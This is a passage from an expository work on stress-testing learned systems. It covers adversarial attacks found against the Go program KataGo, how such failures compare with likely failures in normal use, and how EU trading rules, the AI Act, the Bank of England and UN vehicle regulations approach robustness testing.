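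Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training. After Wu added positions from the attacks on the December version, the win rate of the old ring attack fell from 65% to 3%. The longer version of the study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), reports that the new opponent then needed 293 days of training on one graphics processor to beat the May version. A person who has learned to deal with one of these rings can deal with them all, but KataGo learned to handle only particular kinds.

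The nine rounds gave partial protection. An opponent that had not taken part in them won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the defended program lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it had started from.

The attack on the vision transformer shows that this weakness also occurs outside convolutional networks. It is weaker evidence of how hard such a program is to attack, because the opponent had used more than four times as much computing power as the program's training. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may stop exploring. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

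One opponent found a new attack. It arranged the board so that KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could remove, or an endless supply. The answer so far is somewhere in between, since most of the effective attacks exploit the same weakness but nobody in these studies managed to remove it.

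A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The original opponent made little progress for several hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against a version of KataGo that used plenty of search. A tester with less computing time would have stopped before finding that strategy and passed the program.

### Where matters stood in 2026

Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger and stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing in May 2024, so the win rates they reported may not apply to the newest versions. Two events in 2026 provide some later evidence.

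In July, Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, played a three-game series against KataGo. He had two extra stones at the start, worth about 17 points, and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He apparently won the third too, judging by PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

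凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August that people can beat the best programs by "playing dumb". He said that when a person makes chaotic moves, the program follows them until it collapses, even if the program starts with nine extra stones. This resembles Pelrine's result, but the article doesn't identify any program version or describe a test.

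If Ke is right, the gap between average and worst-case strength is still very large. One of the world's best players needs a two-stone head start to beat the program by good play, while someone who knows the trick can give the program nine stones and still win. Somebody would have to train a new opponent against the newest KataGo to find out whether this is true of it.

### Compared with a search for likely failures

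The Go opponent and the agent in adaptive stress testing both learn by trial and error to make a fixed system fail, but only the stress-testing agent loses reward for choosing unlikely disturbances.

Suppose two 100-move strategies always beat KataGo. A human player would choose each move of the first strategy one time in 1,000, and each move of the second one time in 100. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −691 for the first and −461 for the second. Adaptive stress testing would score the second strategy higher because it is closer to normal play. The Go opponent's training would reward both equally, so the opponent's wins don't show how often KataGo would lose this way in normal use.

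A tester who wanted to know that could add the same penalty to the Go opponent's reward, using a model of how people play. The result would be the least unusual game that beats KataGo. But the penalty would be a mistake when testing a program that faces real opponents, because someone who wants to win has no reason to play normally.

### When there is no opponent

Many non-language systems, such as weather models and X-ray classifiers, have no opponent choosing inputs to make them fail, so it is reasonable to ask whether their developers should care about failures that only an opponent would provoke.

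There is a good case for ignoring such weaknesses. The ring attack takes a long series of moves that would be foolish against anyone else, and years of normal use did not reveal it. Defences can also weaken a program's ordinary play, as happened after the nine rounds. A forecaster would be unwise to accept worse daily forecasts to protect against a weather pattern that will never occur. Similarly, a camera's random noise may have almost no chance of producing the tiny change that an attack computes to fool an image classifier.

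One counterargument is that the opponent only reveals the fault, since KataGo's network misjudges rings whoever builds them, and rings sometimes occur in normal play. Some serious faults also appear without a clever opponent. Wang and colleagues designed a board position, very unlike a real game, from which Black can always win with a simple strategy. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time, although neither side had trained to exploit the other. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that made random legal moves, although a little search largely fixed this.

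For a system without opponents, the important measure is how often normal use reaches the inputs on which it fails. Suppose a ring of stones decides one Go game in 50,000, and KataGo gets half of those wrong. No single player would notice, but a service that runs ten million games a year would lose 100 of them this way. Those losses are harmless in Go, but the same failure rate in a car's braking software would be dangerous.

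The range of inputs that cause a failure helps show whether it could happen by accident. A failure that depends on one exact input probably never will. The ring attack works with rings of different sizes, in different places and around different shapes, so any natural position with the same feature might set it off. Wang and colleagues also describe another team's attack, which made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to the board, including one that KataGo itself would have had to choose. That attack is weak evidence about real games, because anyone who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

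A tester can vary the failing input at random to see whether the failure persists, or search records of normal use for the same feature. For example, the tester could collect every ring of stones in an archive of human games and compare KataGo's evaluations with what happened to the stones. One carmaker already had a match from normal use for the optimised shirt pattern, because its software had missed pedestrians in ordinary clothes.

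Developers should also be careful about assuming that a system will never have opponents. Other drivers may learn that an automated car always gives way and start cutting in front of it. They would not need to train a program to find the weakness, and neither did Pelrine, who needed only the records of games won by somebody else's program.

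## Stress tests in law: trading algorithms, high-risk AI and automated cars

EU law requires trading firms to test their software under overload once a year and sets the size of the overload. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. UN rules for automated cars combine fixed tests with general duties. Compliance with fixed tests is easier to check, but general duties can cover failures that lawmakers did not foresee.

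### Twice the recent peak

Trading algorithms are programs that place, change and cancel orders on a market, often too quickly for anyone to review each decision. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, governs the firms that use them. It does not distinguish between trading rules written by a person and those a program learned from past prices.

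A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and after any substantial change. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in an unintended way or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it "continues to work effectively in stressed market conditions". The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems. Algorithms that only suggest trades for people to carry out by hand are exempt.

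Article 10 adds an annual stress test with two compulsory parts. In the first, the firm runs its systems at twice the highest number of messages (such as orders and price updates) that it sent and received in the previous six months. In the second, it runs them at twice its highest volume of trading in the same period.

Suppose a firm handled 40 million messages and traded 3 million shares on its busiest day in the past six months. It must show that its systems can cope with 80 million messages and 6 million shares. The firm can measure both numbers, and a supervisor can check them against its records.

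This simple rule still allows an easy test, because Article 10 does not specify whether the peak is measured per day or per second. Spread evenly over a trading day of eight and a half hours, 80 million messages come to about 2,600 per second. If the firm's busiest second had 20,000 messages, its systems could pass the test at a rate far below that. A test at double the busiest second's rate would require 40,000 messages per second.

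The six-month window causes another problem. If the same firm handled 120 million messages in one day during a crisis eight months ago, that day no longer counts, and the required load is now a third lower than what the firm actually handled. The test therefore becomes easier after a calm six months, even though the calm doesn't reduce the load that the next crisis could bring.

### A market the algorithm has not seen

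A load test is still worthwhile, since an overloaded system may trade on prices that are several seconds old. But the test shows little about whether the algorithm makes sensible decisions.

A trading strategy might learn from calm years that a share usually recovers after falling by 1%, and so buy 1,000 shares after each such fall. If the price then falls by 1% twenty times in a row, from €100 to about €82, the strategy will hold 20,000 shares, bought at an average of about €90, and will have lost about €167,000. Passing the load test at any multiple of the firm's peak would not prevent this loss, because the strategy sends only twenty orders and would make the same decisions however many its systems could handle.

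Other parts of RTS 6 deal with this danger more directly. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the algorithm's positions and on the number and value of its orders. It must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". These controls work whatever the cause of the failure, but they only contain the damage. If the firm had capped the position at 10,000 shares, it would still have lost about €129,000, because the strategy bought its first shares at the highest prices.

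The requirement that trading algorithms work in stressed markets also covers the strategy's decisions, and Article 10 mentions "market stresses" as well as increased order flows. But the regulation does not specify which market conditions to simulate, so the firm chooses them.

When a tester replays a past crash, the recorded prices do not react to the algorithm's orders. If it sells 100,000 shares in the replay, the next price is the same as if it had sold none, whereas in a real market the sale might push the price down and cause other programs to sell. A simulated market can react, but its results depend on how realistically the tester has modelled the other traders, a difficulty engineers also had with simulated pilots.

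The tester also needs a suitable test oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether an algorithm passes. A sound strategy can lose money in a crash, so failing every algorithm that makes a loss would reject many sound ones. It would be better to fail an algorithm that exceeds its limits, sends orders faster and faster as prices fall, or keeps trading after an instruction to stop.

### Two meanings of an AI stress test in finance

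In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests, to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. Such a test could examine either an AI system in a difficult market or a bank in a crisis caused by AI. The Committee's stated purpose better fits the second kind of test, as do most of the regulators' plans.

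Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests are valuable but rejected the Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She wrote that the Bank was analysing a range of economic scenarios involving AI and adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. She said firms did not yet appear to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but warned that the risks could increase rapidly.

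The FCA replied that its existing rules cover AI. It pointed to its supervision of firms, sandboxes and live testing, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes one sandbox that gives firms computing power and real-world datasets for experiments. Its summary of the FCA's reply lists no plan for an AI stress test. A firm could run a stress test in a sandbox, but it would choose the conditions itself.

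According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank now plans to include a scenario involving the most capable AI models in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience. The test will examine how institutions respond to disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of such models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

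The Bank may also use turmoil caused by AI as its next system-wide scenario, which would follow a shock through banks, insurers and investors together. It had not decided by late October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The Bank's current scenario, about private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

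A bank could do well in all of these exercises while using a trading model that fails in an unfamiliar market. The Bank's simulation work comes closer to testing the models themselves. The Bank and its foreign counterparts are studying when AI trading agents might "herd", all reacting in the same way and making a market shock worse.

Testing each firm separately can miss this failure. Suppose one algorithm responds to bad news by selling 1% of a share's normal daily volume, which barely moves the price. If thirty firms use models trained on similar data, together they may try to sell 30% at the same moment. Each model would still stay within its own limits and pass its test. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined this kind of interaction between agents at different institutions.

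Breeden's evidence is a fair reason not to demand a full test of AI traders from every bank immediately, but not a good reason to delay building one, because firms may adopt the technology faster than a realistic simulator can be developed. By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was citing recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and groups of them are hard to control.

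### Robust systems and adversarially tested models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets separate duties for two kinds of AI. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
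|---|---|---|
| Typical example | Software that ranks job applicants | A leading developer's largest language model |
| Errors and faults | The system must be "as resilient as possible" | No equivalent duty |
| Attacks | The system must resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, where relevant | The developer must run and document adversarial tests |
| Required score | None | None |
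| Applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025 |

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and cybersecure throughout their life, and their instructions for use must state how accurate they are. It suggests backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. Article 15 does not require a stress test by name, but Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set beforehand.

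Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks. An annex gives "red teaming" as an example of such testing, so the disputed term now appears in EU law. A developer can comply even if the tests uncover serious weaknesses, as long as it also assesses and mitigates the risks.

Neither article covers most of the systems in the earlier cases. The Act leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own product laws, although lawmakers must take the high-risk requirements into account when they update those laws. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not trading, weather forecasting or playing Go. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, including some protein models. Article 15 applies most clearly to medical image models, because many are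 regulated medical devices. An image classifier may be high-risk or unregulated, depending on the product that uses it.

### What the EU postponed

Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it shortly before that date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay is 16 months for the first group and a year for the second.

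The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. So in December 2026 the AI Act requires the developer of a large language model to test it adversarially, but does not yet require the developer of an X-ray classifier to make it robust. The classifier's developer must still comply with medical device law.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, states that the lack of standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable argument, since a company can hardly prove that a system is "as resilient as possible" without an agreed way to measure resilience. However, the delay also means that the public waits longer for the protection.

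The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the categories that can make AI in a product high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. For example, a camera system that inspects welds has a safety function if its maker sells it to find cracks that could make a bridge collapse, but not if the maker sells it to find cosmetic flaws, even if a factory comes to rely on it for both. A company can thus influence whether the robustness duty applies by how it describes the product, much as a carmaker influences its tests by how it defines the operational design domain.

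### Standards that measure without setting a pass mark

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to help developers meet Article 15. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, authorities will presume that systems following it comply with the parts of the law it covers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the aim as turning the legal requirements into concrete processes companies can follow.

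ISO and IEC already have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (2021) describes statistical, formal and empirical methods. The empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, such as the proofs that researchers applied to ACAS Xu.

One of the properties in that second part is stability, which means that a system's answer stays the same throughout a given range of inputs. For a classifier f and a picture x, a developer might try to prove that

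f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x

Another property is reachability, or where a system can end up after several steps. It suits collision avoidance because each piece of advice affects the situation in which the computer gives the next.

These standards do not fix a value of ε. One company could prove that its classifier is stable when brightness changes by 1%, and another could prove it for 30%. Both would have followed the method correctly, but the first result would be close to a false acceptance for an outdoor camera.

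A general standard can't set one range for every product, but it can require the developer to publish the range and explain the choice, which would let a buyer reject the 1% result.

### A formula for cars that cut in

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver constantly supervising. It originally allowed up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Countries that apply the regulation check each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it with such a system. American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles, so the regulator mostly acts after a failure.

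The original version contains a precise boundary test. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second, 6 is the assumed braking rate in m/s², and 0.35 seconds allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

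If the automated car is travelling at 16 metres per second and the other vehicle at 6, the difference is 10, so the limit is 0.83 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. At that closing speed, the limit is equivalent to a gap of 11.8 metres. A car fails if it crashes when the gap is 13 metres, but the formula does not require it to avoid a collision when the gap is 10 metres.

This rule avoids many false rejections because it is calculated from what a car can physically do. It is also harder to design a car to fit this rule than to fit a single test, because the formula gives a limit for every speed and the testing organisation chooses the speeds and distances. The track tests include a stationary obstacle and a vehicle ahead that brakes, and the regulation treats the listed tests as a minimum.

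The manufacturer must also pass an audit of how it identified hazards and made the system safe. After selling the cars, it must monitor them for safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the authorities.

### A safety case for the whole journey

Motorway lane-keeping is a narrow task, but a robotaxi in a city meets too many situations for a regulator to write a formula for each. The UN has therefore developed broader rules for automated driving systems. These rules rely mainly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

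The draft rules combine several kinds of evidence.

- The manufacturer shows how it manages safety throughout the company, and an authority audits this.
- It tests the software in scenarios that cover ordinary traffic, critical situations and system failures. If it uses simulation, it must show that the simulator is credible.
- Testers check the manufacturer's claims on a track, where they can safely repeat dangerous situations, and on public roads, where they meet situations nobody planned.
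- The manufacturer monitors the cars in service and reports safety problems.

A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts such rules, for a vote in June. Such regulations normally take effect at least six months after countries are formally notified of their adoption, so even if the vote happens on schedule, authorities could not approve cars under the new rules before 2027. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's approval system.

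Monitoring is particularly important for software that changes after approval, as Waymo's did before its school-bus failures. But monitoring finds a fault only after it has appeared on the road, so the manufacturer still needs to run regression tests before each release.

### Numbers, arguments and hidden tests

Fixed numerical tests have practical advantages. A small firm knows what it has to do, a supervisor without much expertise can check the result, and different companies have to meet the same standard. It is also much easier to prove that a company skipped a required test than to prove that its system could have been more resilient.

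The weakness is that developers may design for the test. Volkswagen did so fraudulently with its diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. Developers can also do this without being dishonest. A trading firm that buys enough servers to handle twice its peak load has complied with that part of the rule, and its managers may see little reason to spend money simulating an unfamiliar market. Similarly, models trained on the kinds of image damage used in a public test do better on that test without becoming robust to other kinds.

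A safety case can cover failures that no fixed test includes, and the manufacturer has to explain why it tested some situations and left out others. But the manufacturer selects the evidence and usually knows far more about the system than the authority does. A long, well-written argument may rest on a simulator whose road works look nothing like real ones. If the authority lacks the staff and access to find that out, the safety case may give less protection than a crude test.

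For learned systems, a better rule would require the method and the pass criterion to be published but the test cases to be kept secret. RTS 6 already lets firms use an exchange's test environment. An exchange could run each new algorithm through fifty simulated markets that the firm has never seen, and fail any algorithm that breaks its declared limits or does not stop on command. The exchange would have to replace the markets regularly, because firms would learn about them from repeated attempts. It could also run a simple, cautious strategy through the same markets and discard any market in which even that strategy could not stay within its limits.

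This would cost more than a test that only doubles last month's message count, and firms would want to be able to appeal if they failed in a market they considered unrealistic. The UN rules for lane-keeping show that a modest version is workable. Under those rules, manufacturers know the formula but not which speeds and distances the testers will choose.
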